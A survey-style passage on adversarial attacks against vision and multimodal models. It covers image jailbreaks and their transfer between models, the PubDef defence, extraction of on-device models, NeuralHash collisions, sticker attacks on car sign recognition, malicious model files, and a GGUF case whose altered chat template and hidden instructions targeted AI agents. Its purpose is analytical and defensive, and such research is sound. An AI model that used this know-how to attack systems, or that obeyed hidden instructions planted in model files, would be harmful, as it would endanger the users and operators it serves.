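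Qian and Kang also tested how much their attack depended on CLIP. It succeeded 82% of the time against a model with a CLIP encoder, 52% with EVA-CLIP, a larger related encoder, and 45% and 39% with two encoders from outside the CLIP family. They call this check preliminary, but it suggests that a different encoder reduces transfer without preventing it. *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also found that attacks still transferred when the surrogates were from outside the CLIP family, so a shared encoder cannot fully explain the transfer.

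### Where transfer fails

Simple attacks transfer poorly between ordinary models. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports that plain PGD attacks meant to stop a model from matching pictures with their captions succeeded 95% of the time on the surrogate model they were built on, but only 22% to 34% of the time on three other models.

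Methods that worked on older commercial models can also do much worse on newer ones. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that M-Attack, a method from 2025, succeeded on 68.1% of pairs with GPT-4o but 23.0% with GPT-5.4. Two other recent methods, COA and AnyAttack, succeeded on at most 1% of pairs with any of the six commercial models tested.

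This does not mean that newer models are steadily becoming safer. Wang and colleagues' own attack succeeded on 60.8% of pairs with GPT-5.4, and Jia and colleagues' later reached 67.2% on the same model, almost three times the rate of the 2025 method. Other companies' updates brought no clear improvement. Wang and colleagues' attack did better on Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than on Claude 4.6 (69.2%). Jia and colleagues' did worse on Claude Opus 5 than on Opus 4.8, but better on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash. An operator who tests a new model only with last year's attacks could easily overestimate its resistance.

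Results for rival methods also depend on who runs them. All three teams measured nearly the same success rate for M-Attack on GPT-5.4, between 21.9% and 23.4%, which is reassuring, although Jia was on two of the teams. But for AdvDiffVLM, which uses an image generator, Jia and colleagues measured a success rate of 27.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Yuan and colleagues measured 1% on a set of 100 pairs. At least some of the very low scores for older methods may therefore reflect how other researchers ran them.

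Attacks with a different goal may not transfer. One such attack is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested more than 40 multimodal models with images designed to make a model comply with many different harmful requests. The images rarely worked on models other than those used to create them. They transferred partially only between models that had started from identical weights and differed in their later training.

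*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers a possible explanation. Its experiments compared changes to an image's pixels with changes made directly to the numbers inside a classifier. The pixel changes could transfer to other classifiers, while the internal changes hardly ever did, except to some extent in the first layer. Every model receives the same pixels, but separately trained models represent them differently. An image jailbreak may work by producing internal numbers that steer one language model but would have a different meaning in another. An image that resembles a lorry to several encoders doesn't have this problem, since any competent multimodal model can represent a lorry. Later research has had more success with jailbreaks, though, and "Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations" describes image attacks that did transfer to models on other platforms.

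### What a successful attack means in practice

The success rates depend on a model's judgement of what counts as a success. *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* had the same answers from its jailbreak attack graded by five volunteers and two other models. The success rate was 77% by the volunteers' majority verdict, and 65% and 68% by the two models. In another jailbreak study, *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026), replacing GPT-4o with a different judge lowered the rate only from 82.0% to 81.1%. Judges can therefore differ by about ten points, but they do not always. Neither study tested judges on comparing two descriptions, which is probably easier than deciding whether an answer is harmful.

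The failed methods provide a rough check on GPT-4o's grading. COA and AnyAttack scored close to zero on the commercial models, so the grading can't often have counted a match where there was none. False matches may have been more common with the open model Gemma 3 27B. Four weak attacks scored 9% to 16% on it but at most 2% on every other model in Yuan and colleagues' test, perhaps because its descriptions were vague enough to fit many pictures.

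Even a correct grade shows only that the model described the wrong subject when asked for a description. Jia and colleagues did not test whether the attack would get a banned picture past a moderation service, which might use several models, compare uploads with known images or refer doubtful cases to a person. They also submitted image files directly, with control over every pixel. Their budget of 16/255 is twice the 8/255 used in many laboratory tests, and an attentive viewer may notice the change. In three examples, the altered images had an average structural similarity of 0.77 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical.

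Routine image processing gives limited protection. In a test with 100 pairs, JPEG compression reduced the attack's average success rate on six commercial models from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood reduced it to 60.5%. The best of the six defences, a model trained to clean up altered images, reduced it only to 58.7%. An attacker who knew about the filter could probably do better, because Jia and colleagues did not adapt their attack to any of these defences. The 100 pairs were also easier to attack than average, since the same attack on the same six models succeeded on only 75.0% of the full 1,000.

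Qian and Kang's shopping test comes closer to real harm, since a dishonest seller could profit from such an attack. But they gave the attacker the page layout in advance, let the model make only one choice and used no live shop. Cruder methods also led GPT-4o to the expensive product, 19% of the time with "Best Deal" written on the picture and 22% of the time with an advertising pop-up. When they added a separate price check before each purchase to an open shopping agent, an attack that used the agent's own weights succeeded 12% of the time instead of 82%, but the agent's accuracy without an attack fell from 96% to 88%.

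These studies establish that an operator cannot rely on secret weights to stop attacks that make small, deliberate changes to an image. Stateful detection doesn't help either if the attacker submits only one image. Whether a wrong description causes harm depends on what the surrounding system does with it.

### Training a closed model against public ones

An operator can treat the public models as a known threat and prepare for them. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, designed a training method for image classifiers on this principle. They assume that the operator keeps the weights secret and detects or blocks long series of queries, and ask which attacks would remain. Their answer is a threat model with three parts:

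- The attacker has full access to every public model trained for the same task and can use any known method to compute attacks on it.
- The attacker cannot train or fine-tune a model, because of a lack of data, skill or money.
- The attacker can submit altered images to the closed model but cannot use its answers to improve them over many queries.

Under these rules, the attacker only has to choose a public model and an attack method, so *s* models and *a* methods give *s* × *a* possible choices. Sitawarin and colleagues treat this as a game in which the attacker tries to lower the classifier's accuracy and the defender tries to raise it.

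In the simple version of the game, the defender trains a separate classifier against each possible attack and picks one of them for each image. Suppose there are two attacks, and each classifier labels 95% of images correctly against the attack it was trained on and 45% against the other. If the defender always uses the first classifier, the attacker will choose the second attack and accuracy will be 45%. If the defender picks at random, accuracy will be 70% against either attack. Sitawarin and colleagues calculated the best strategies for a real game with four public models and PGD as the only attack method, and found that the defender's expected accuracy was 73.0%.

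In the second version, the defender can train one classifier against all the attacks together, by minimising

L(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(f(xᵢ′), y).

Here f is the classifier, x is an ordinary image with label y, and xᵢ′ is the same image altered by attack i. The weight πᵢ is the probability that the attacker chooses that attack. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best strategies for this version. But when the defender assumed that all four attacks were equally likely, the resulting classifier was right 90.4% to 96.3% of the time, depending on the attack. This single classifier, trained on all four attacks, did much better than a random choice among four classifiers each trained on one attack.

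The formula resembles that of ordinary adversarial training, which has to compute new attacks throughout because they depend on the weights of the model being trained. PubDef's attacks come from public models whose weights do not change, so the defender can compute them once in advance. The researchers estimate that 50 rounds of training take about half as long as with adversarial training.

### Choosing the public models

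Training against every public model would take a lot of computation, and it is unnecessary. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the way a public model was trained mattered most. They sorted the models into four groups by training method: ordinary training, adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel value, adversarial training with a limit on the overall change, and training to cope with corruption such as noise or blur. PubDef uses one model from each group, except on ImageNet, where it uses three models in total because the researchers found hardly any public models trained with a limit on the overall change.

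Each group of models improves accuracy under attack. In tests with four source models, leaving out the one trained under an overall limit reduced this accuracy by 28.5 percentage points, and leaving out the one trained on corrupted images reduced it by 31.7. Adding more models from the same groups, for a total of 8, 12 or all 24 public models, raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about the same amount.

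The researchers tested the finished classifiers against 264 attacks, made by pairing each of 24 public models with each of 11 attack methods, and reported accuracy under the strongest attack. The ImageNet results follow.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.4% | 0% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 63.0% | 36.2% |
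| PubDef | 78.6% | 62–63% |

PubDef lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about two percentage points, or roughly 18,000 additional errors per million images. The adversarially trained model would make about 174,000 additional errors and still be much weaker against these attacks. However, its larger loss of accuracy comes with protection against attackers who know its weights, which PubDef does not offer.

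PubDef had trained on only three of the 264 ImageNet attacks. Its accuracy was 70.6% under the strongest of those three, and less than eight points lower under the unfamiliar attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that transfer attacks are more alike than researchers had assumed. The common patterns that let an attack on one model work on another also let a defender resist many attacks by training against a few of them.

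The strongest attack still causes errors on about one in five of the images that PubDef would otherwise label correctly. An attacker who does not care which image gets through can therefore prepare and submit several.

### What PubDef's assumptions exclude

The most doubtful assumption is that attackers cannot train their own surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could collect images and pay people to label them, or use the closed model's answers as labels. The second route is a form of model extraction, and Anthropic has reported distillation campaigns in which organisations collected answers on a very large scale. A surrogate trained this way might share more of the target's errors than any public model does, and PubDef would not have trained against that surrogate.

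PubDef also needs an added defense against query attacks. On CIFAR-10, a Square attack with 1,000 queries reduced its accuracy from 96.1% to 8.8%, while the best adversarially trained model kept 67.3%. Adding random noise to each input image raised PubDef's accuracy under this attack to 79.8%, slightly above the 78.9% of the adversarially trained model with the same noise. But the noise also lowered PubDef's accuracy on unaltered images to 88.9%, which removed much of its advantage on them.

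The PubDef tests cover only classifiers with fixed labels and attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. They exclude attackers who crop a picture or cover part of it, so Gilmer and colleagues' objection to small perturbation budgets seems to apply. Attacks have also improved since 2023. When Sitawarin and colleagues combined four public models as surrogates, the attack on their CIFAR-10 classifier was no stronger than the best attack from a single model. In the 2026 tests on multimodal models, combining surrogates made attacks several times as successful. Those attacks had a different aim, so the results do not refute PubDef, but its figures may not hold for a current multimodal model.

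PubDef gives no protection once an attacker has the weights. A PGD attack computed on the defended model reduced its accuracy to 0%, so a single leak of the weights would remove the benefit. For the same reason, Sitawarin and colleagues advise against relying on PubDef for models that run on users' own devices, where an attacker can extract the weights from the software.

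## How exposed is a vision model inside a phone or a car?

A vision model in a phone app or a car runs on hardware that belongs to the customer, so a skilled owner may be able to copy the model even if its developer sells it as closed. Researchers have copied models out of many phone apps, and in a large collection of Android apps released since 2020, about half of the model files had no protection. Encryption and secure hardware make copying slower and harder but do not make it impossible. Commercial cars have proved harder to fool. When researchers tested altered road signs on four recent car models, most of the signs had no effect, but two attacks made one car model miss a stop sign every time.

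### Why a shipped model is exposed

Developers put models on phones so that an app can respond quickly, work without a connection and keep users' pictures off the network. This also reduces the load on the developers' servers. But *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) points out that the model is then stored on devices that the model's owner cannot trust.

Anyone can download and unpack an app's installation package, and the model is often a separate file inside it. If the developer has encrypted that file, the app still has to decrypt it before use, so a readable copy appears in the phone's memory, where an attacker who controls the phone can search for it.

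All users of an app usually have the same weights, so one successful extraction puts them all at risk. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) describes how an attacker can study a model taken from one device and then attack other devices to which they have only black-box access. Rate limits, prices and stateful detection have no effect on an attacker who queries the model on their own phone.

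### How many models are unprotected

Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores. They checked whether model files were encrypted by measuring their entropy, which is how random the data look on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted files scored almost exactly 8, and most unencrypted model files scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Of the 1,468 apps that used machine learning on the phone, 602 (41%) left their models unprotected.

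The researchers then ran apps with encrypted models and searched the phone's memory. They recovered models from 66% of the protected apps they analysed, including some with several layers of encryption. Developers often buy the same model from the same supplier, so the 18 distinct models they recovered affected 347 apps. With the 602 unprotected apps, that makes 949 exposed apps, or about 65% of the total. Most of the recovered models were commercial products for tasks such as recognising faces, checking that a live person is in front of the camera, and reading identity or bank cards.

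Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors and heard back from five. Two had not known about the leaks or their impact, and two knew about the problem but had no good solution.

A newer count, *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), repeated the search on Android apps released from 2020 onwards. Another, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), examined the models Apple builds into its own operating systems.

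| Study | Software examined | Models found | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 Android apps | In 1,468 apps | 41% of these apps |
| Nayan and colleagues | About 210,000 Android apps | 16,500 files, 3,000 of them distinct | 49% of files, 34% of distinct models |
| Agyemang and colleagues | Apple system software | 1,137 files and bundles | 32% |

The studies counted different things, so the table does not show a trend. But Nayan and colleagues found that the unprotected share rose between 2020 and 2023 within their own collection. Their two percentages differ because developers reuse unprotected models more often. Each distinct unprotected model appeared about eight times on average, and each of the others about four times.

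Apple's figure counts copies of the same model on different devices separately. Many of the models handle text, sound or battery charging, but others handle faces, scenes and hand gestures. Agyemang and colleagues consider 32% a minimum because their software sampled only part of each file.

Evidence about encrypted models is mixed. Nayan and colleagues tried the 2020 memory-search tool on ten of them and recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps blocked the tool, and others ran the model only for users with a local bank account or a phone number from a certain country. A determined attacker could get past some of these obstacles. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reports that DeMistify, a more automated tool, reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 leading apps. Encryption therefore seems better at preventing quick, large-scale copying than at protecting one valuable model.

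A copied model may also stay useful for a long time. *LLMAID* (2025) cites a survey of 7.3 million Android apps, which found that 56,682 had AI features and concluded that developers do not update their models regularly.

### From a copied file to a working attack

A model file from a phone does not immediately give an attacker white-box access. The software that runs models on phones usually only calculates an answer from an image and cannot produce gradients. Developers also compress models for phones, for example by storing numbers as 8-bit integers, which the usual training software cannot use to calculate gradients. Many attackers therefore used a similar public model as a surrogate.

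Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, extracted 244 models from Android apps and tried to convert them into a form that supports gradients. Existing tools converted only 16. The researchers' own tool, which removes or translates the incompatible parts, converted 92.6% of the models. Most of the converted models gave nearly the same outputs as the originals.

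Attacks built on surrogate models succeeded 10.23% of the time. Attacks calculated on the recovered models succeeded 89.03% of the time with changes to the images that were a hundred times smaller, so most of these apps' protection had come from the inconvenient file format.

A surrogate can work much better if it closely resembles the target. *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack that identified the public model an app's developer had started from, and succeeded against 38 of 53 apps built this way. It also cites a study that attacked iPhone apps using models from the Android versions of the same apps. If a developer protects only one version of an app, attackers may therefore be able to use the model in the other version to attack it.

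The attacker still has to get the altered image into the victim's app. Huang and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle, because users normally take their own pictures. For example, a stranger who has copied a skin-cancer app's model cannot easily change the photograph a patient takes. The obstacle disappears when the attacker is the user, such as someone trying to pass a bank's face check as another person. Many of the models that Sun and colleagues recovered performed this kind of check.

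Someone who controls a device can also alter the model on it. Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes in the weights of an Apple model that decides how to present suggestions, which flipped its answer on seven of eight test inputs. Nothing they inspected checked the weights when the model ran. However, they had to remove Apple's restrictions from their test device first, because Apple's phones normally keep system files on a sealed, read-only volume.

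They did not report this finding to Apple, since it requires control of the device. They did report a model that crashed when an app loaded it, along with two leaks of internal information. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports, saying the findings did not cross a security boundary.

### The case of NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple announced a system for finding known child sexual abuse material among photos that users upload to iCloud. The system included NeuralHash, a vision model that runs on the user's device. It turns each photo into a perceptual hash, a string of bits that should stay the same if someone resizes or compresses the photo. The system then looks for the hash in an encrypted database of known images.

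*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) explains how the hash is calculated. A neural network turns the image into a list of numbers, and each bit of the hash records which side of a fixed plane the list is on. Suppose the list has only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and three bits record whether z₁, z₂ and z₁ − z₂ are positive. A photo with the list (2, 1) has the hash 111. If compression changes the list to (1.9, 1.2), the hash is still 111. If an attacker changes the photo so that the list becomes (1.4, 1.5), the hash becomes 110 and no longer matches.

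An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate which pixel changes will move its output, a list of numbers, across one of the planes that determine the picture's hash, and so change the hash. The same method can give a harmless picture the hash of a banned one.

NeuralHash was already on people's phones before Apple announced the system. A Reddit user called AsuharietYgvar found a version in iOS 14.3 and rebuilt it as a working program, according to AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3*. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) recounts that someone else announced a collision, meaning two different images with the same hash, within hours of the program's publication on 18 August. Early tests described in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) showed that the hash withstood resizing and compression but not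 cropping or rotation, so someone trying to avoid detection might not have needed the weights.

Apple replied that the extracted version was out of date and that the finished system would not use it. This was only a partial answer, because the new version would also have had to run on users' devices, where someone could extract it.

Educated Guesswork, a website about internet security, describes a further safeguard in Apple's design. Once an account had enough matches, Apple's servers would check versions of the matching photos with a second, independent hash, and human reviewers would examine any that matched again. To frame someone with harmless-looking pictures, an attacker would have to fool the model on the phone, a second model they had never seen, and the reviewers.

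The server check does not help against evasion, because it never examines photos that NeuralHash missed on the phone. Educated Guesswork suggests that keeping NeuralHash secret would make evasion harder, since an attacker could not tell whether changing a photo had altered its hash. But secrecy would weaken Apple's claim that outsiders could verify the system.

### Encryption and secure hardware

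Developers can make copying harder in several ways. Nayan and colleagues measured the decryption time in the table below. The other results come from Huang and colleagues' survey of published defences.

| Protection | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the model file | Nobody can read the file in the app package without the key | 0.02 seconds to decrypt 1 megabyte on a Pixel 6 phone |
| Disguising the structure and weights (DynaMO) | An attacker recovers 52.5% of the weights instead of 98.8% | 28% more memory |
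| Tying the model to its app (MMGuard) | A copied model gives wrong answers without the app's key | About 0.45 seconds more at start-up; worked for 37 of 43 apps |
| Keeping a few weights in secure hardware (NNSplitter) | The rest of the model is only 10% accurate | Secure storage, and extra steps to restore the weights |
| Running a whole language model in secure hardware (TZ-LLM) | The phone's main software cannot read the weights | 5–28% longer until the first word, then 1–5% slower |

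Encryption requires so few resources that developers have little reason to leave a valuable model unencrypted. The weakness of encryption is key management. Nayan and colleagues note that some developers ship the key in the same package as the model, and an attacker who lacks the key can still look for the decrypted copy in memory.

A more basic limit of disguising a model is that the phone must still carry out the original calculation to give the right answer, however thoroughly the developer scrambles the weights. Someone who watches the app run can observe that calculation. Checks that tie a model to its app have a similar weakness, because the attacker can alter the code that performs them.

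A phone can keep a model's weights out of readable memory by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a secure part of the processor that the rest of the phone, including its operating system, cannot inspect. This protected area usually has little memory and cannot easily use the fast chips on which phones run neural networks, so many designs protect only part of the model. NNSplitter, for example, hides 500 of the 25 million weights in a classifier, or 0.002%.

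An attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing part of a split model, so the 10% accuracy figure does not prove that such a split is safe. Huang and colleagues describe ArrowMatch, an attack on language models whose weights are scrambled to hide them before they are sent to a faster, unprotected chip. The attack compares the scrambled weights with those of the public model the developer built on, and uses the similarities to recover the private weights. A newer defence, ArrowCloak, makes this comparison much harder, but it makes the model take about 46% longer to run.

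These systems are also hard to use. Nayan and colleagues spent considerable effort setting up ShadowNet, which splits each model between secure hardware and a graphics chip. They reproduced its published results in an emulator but could not test it on models from real apps. Huang and colleagues conclude that phones still lack a widely used way to run models in secure hardware without extra work by the developer.

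### Leaks through power, timing and memory

A chip can also reveal information through a side channel, a physical effect of the calculation such as its power use or timing. A large layer takes longer to calculate than a small one and uses memory in a different pattern. An attacker who records these differences can infer the order, type and size of the layers without reading the model file.

In one power attack that Huang and colleagues describe, the attacker records the power use of public models with known architectures. The attacker then trains a program to recognise each architecture from these recordings and uses it to identify the hidden model. Another attack, DeepCache, measures how a running model uses the processor's cache, a small, fast store for recent data. It infers the types and settings of the layers and recovers weights, though in the altered form the phone uses for speed.

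Even the architecture alone helps an attacker choose a better surrogate, but it helps less than the weights do, as Mądry and colleagues showed in a test with separately trained copies.

Side channels are a greater threat from a device's owner than from a stranger, because the owner can attach measuring equipment and repeat the same calculation many times, while a remote attacker usually has to get a program running on the device. Published attacks can also be hard to repeat. Nayan and colleagues reproduced the original results of DeepSniffer, which infers architectures from memory traffic, but the tool failed on models they collected from real apps. *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* also found practical limitations when testing such attacks on a modern commercial AI chip.

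Chip designers and developers can hide the patterns by shuffling memory accesses, adding dummy ones or disguising layer sizes. These measures often require changes to the hardware or to the software that runs the model, and each protects against only some leaks. A phone could in principle do all the model's calculations on encrypted data, but Nayan and colleagues consider this far too slow for real apps.

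### Splitting the model with a server

A developer can also keep part of the model off the device. The phone might run the first layers and send the resulting numbers to a server, which runs the rest. An attacker who opens the phone then gets only those layers. The operator sees the queries again and can limit them or look for suspicious series of them.

HybridTEE, one of the designs in Huang and colleagues' survey, splits a model between secure hardware on the phone and on a remote server, mainly because the phone has little secure memory.

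Splitting a model between the phone and a server gives up much of the benefit of having it on the phone. The app needs a connection, answers take longer, and information derived from the user's picture leaves the device. If the part on the phone is a vision encoder, it may also be enough for an attack, because an image that causes errors in the encoder's output can cause errors in the layers on the server.

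A separate model on the server, like the second hash in Apple's design, avoids this weakness because it examines the image independently. It works best when the server checks every image, including those the phone has passed as harmless.

### Road signs and commercial cars

Many cars have a camera behind the windscreen and a model that finds road signs in its images. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found evidence of such systems at 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. They knew of no general method for extracting the models from these cars, so they tested transfer attacks.

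A hiding attack puts stickers on a real sign so that the car does not detect it. An appearing attack makes the car detect a sign where there is none. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on real cars. They used three methods from earlier research (RP2, SIB and FTE) and made the stickers using two public models that have different designs. Nobody had published the code for these attacks, so they recreated it with advice from the original researchers.

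The researchers tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, whose names they kept confidential. One car recognised stop signs, two recognised speed-limit signs, and one recognised both. They attacked each of these five functions using three methods and two surrogate models, making 30 combinations. They repeated each test three times, driving towards the sign on a car-park roof.

| Attack | Success on other models in the original paper | Successful combinations on the cars |
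|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But the two rates measure different things. The earlier researchers mostly counted the share of camera frames in which an attack worked, while Wang and colleagues checked whether the driver saw the correct sign on the display when it mattered.

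Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. Its speed-limit function withstood every attack. An attacker targeting that car model could rent one, try several stickers and keep one that worked. The average over four cars would then be a poor guide to the risk for its drivers.

Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success. A sticker that worked half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. They count every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model each from four of them. They in effect treat all of a brand's cars as having the same system.

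### Spatial memorisation

Some of the failures may be due to a design that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past. To test for this, the researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign every time.

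Because the car keeps a sign on its display after detecting it once, hiding a sign is harder and faking one is easier. If a sticker hides a stop sign perfectly beyond 15 metres but fails at closer range, the attack fails because the car detects the sign at 15 metres. A fake sign that works only at close range succeeds, because one detection is enough.

If an attack works on each detection with probability p, and there are n independent detections, then

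chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ, and chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 20 detections, the results are as follows.

| Chance of success per detection, p | Hiding a sign | Faking a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Almost 0% | 18% |
| 0.1 | Almost 0% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | Almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 12% | Almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 82% | Almost 100% |

To hide the sign on half of all approaches, an attacker would need a sticker that works on 96.6% of detections.

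The number of detections depends on the car's speed and on how long it takes to store a sign. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers 30 metres in 2.7 seconds. If storing a sign takes a full second, the car has fewer than three chances to detect it, and a sticker with p = 0.9 hides the sign about 75% of the time. If one frame is enough and the camera takes 20 per second, the car has about 54 chances, and the same sticker hides the sign 0.3% of the time.

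For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at only 5 miles per hour, which gave the cars five times as long to detect each sign as they would have at 25. Hiding attacks might therefore work more often in ordinary traffic.

### What independence leaves out

In reality, detections are not independent, because consecutive frames show the same sticker in almost the same light and from almost the same angle. An attack that works on one frame will probably work on the next. If all 20 detections always had the same result, a sticker with p = 0.9 would hide the sign 90% of the time instead of 12%, and a fake with p = 0.1 would succeed 10% of the time instead of 88%. If the frames behaved like four independent groups, the figures would be 66% and 34%. Memorisation still favours fake signs, but by less than the formulas suggest.

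The simple formulas also assume that p stays the same as the car approaches. Wang and colleagues instead measured each attack's success at different distances and multiplied the results, though they still treated the stretches of road as independent. With full access to the model under attack, RP2 stickers worked in nearly every frame at 20 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. They succeeded in 56.8% of frames on average, but their estimated chance of hiding the sign for a whole approach was 6.6%. For SIB, the corresponding figures were 87.1% and 45.1%. Extracting the weights from a car would therefore not guarantee a successful hiding attack, at least with these stickers.

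Using the same method, the researchers estimated that SIB's fake signs would succeed 87.6% of the time with full access and 64.2% as transfer attacks. They based these figures on tests of research models and did not try the fake signs on the four cars. An attacker could also put up a convincing copy of an ordinary road sign without knowing any machine learning.

Memorisation cannot explain all the results on real cars. The car that did not store signs withstood all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while the car that the stickers fooled did store them. Differences between the cars' models and the surrogates probably mattered too. Maps are an unlikely explanation because the researchers put the signs up temporarily on a roof.

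The harm from a hidden sign depends on how the car uses the model's output. In many cars, the system only shows a symbol on the dashboard, and an attentive driver can still recognise the sign under the stickers. The risk is greater if the car brakes or changes speed by itself.

Because the car memorises a sign after detecting it for long enough, a defence against a hiding attack needs to restore only one detection of that length, whereas a defence against a fake sign has to block every such detection as the car approaches.

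## What risks does a downloaded model bring to its users?

A downloaded model can harm its users if its file runs malicious code, its weights contain a backdoor, or an attacker has published it under someone else's name. Safer file formats remove much of the risk of malicious code. Backdoors are harder to deal with because inspection finds only some of them. Researchers have proved that in certain networks no efficient test can find a well-made backdoor, even with full access to the weights. Customers of a closed model don't have to load a file that might be malicious, but they can't inspect the weights for backdoors and have to trust the vendor.

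### Files that run code

Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted about 2.1 million of them in January 2026. Many are in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding a saved object, and these instructions can call almost any function on the computer, including one that runs system commands. An attacker who adds such a call to a model file can take over a user's computer as soon as the user loads the model.

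Kellas, Li and colleagues (*PickleBall*, 2025) studied the Hugging Face repositories (folders of model files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them still contained pickle files. Users downloaded models that came only as pickle files more than 400 million times a month.

The SafeTensors format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids the problem by storing only the weights. For pickle files, the widely used PyTorch software has a restricted loader, the default since November 2024, that allows only a short list of approved functions. But the loader rejected at least one model in 15.4% of the pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues sampled, and some software switches it off for that reason. The researchers' own tool identifies the functions a genuine model needs from the source code of the library that produced it, and blocks all others. In a test,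 it stopped all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8% of 252 harmless ones.

Hosting sites also scan files. In October 2025, VirusTotal, which combines many virus scanners, announced that Hugging Face would show users VirusTotal's scan results before they download a file (VirusTotal, 2025). But scanners can miss new attacks. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes an attack that evaded scanners 63% of the time and also got past PyTorch's restricted loader.

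A safe format for the weights does not fully protect users if the model also needs custom code. This code can run on the user's computer during loading if the user allows it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.7% of the total. All 16 repositories of OpenMMLab, a collection of mainly vision models, rely on such code, though its maintainers review every contribution. None of the five hosting sites in the study fully isolated custom code from the rest of the computer.

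Attackers have also misused GGUF, a popular format for running language models locally. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) reports that a security specialist named Düzgün found five malicious repositories in November 2026, with 2,428 downloads in total. In the campaign he studied most closely, the attackers had hidden a Windows program in the model file and altered the chat template, the text that the software puts around each question. This made the model begin its answers with a command to start the hidden program. Users were safe unless they ran the command. Three of the repositories instead contained hidden instructions for AI agents, which might run a malicious script without asking anyone.

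Counts of dangerous models vary widely. The first two in the table come from earlier research cited by Pradhan and colleagues, and the third comes from *4M Models Scanned* by Protect AI, a security company that scans Hugging Face.

| Scan | Examined | Found |
|---|---|---|
| MalHug | About 760,000 models | 91 malicious models |
| ModelTracer | 12,793 models | 14 malicious models |
| Protect AI, up to April 2025 | 4.47 million model versions | Unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models |
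| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3.27 million repositories | 5 malicious repositories |

Protect AI's figure is so high because the company flags any way for a file to run code, even if the code is harmless. The first two scans counted only malicious models, and found about one in 8,400 and one in 900. Düzgün's published tool checks GGUF files, so his scan probably missed malicious models in other formats.

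### Impersonated models

Users can lower these risks by choosing well-known publishers, but attackers can imitate them. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a copy of the page for OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that removes personal information from text. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the page included instructions to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer linked six more repositories to the same program. A safe format for the weights would not have protected the victims, because they ran a separate script.

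The fake page reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* quotes HiddenLayer as saying the download count was almost certainly inflated, so the number of victims is unknown.

Popularity is a poor sign of safety. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign in November 2026 that used 3,501 Hugging Face demonstration pages and 201 model repositories, some of them empty. On GitHub, a code-sharing site, the attackers' accounts had given one another about 340,000 stars, the site's mark of approval.

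Checking the publisher's name does not help if an attacker has taken over the real publisher's account, a case that Siddiq and colleagues also consider. Users can limit this risk by specifying the exact version to download, so that they don't automatically receive a later replacement.

### How a model learns a backdoor

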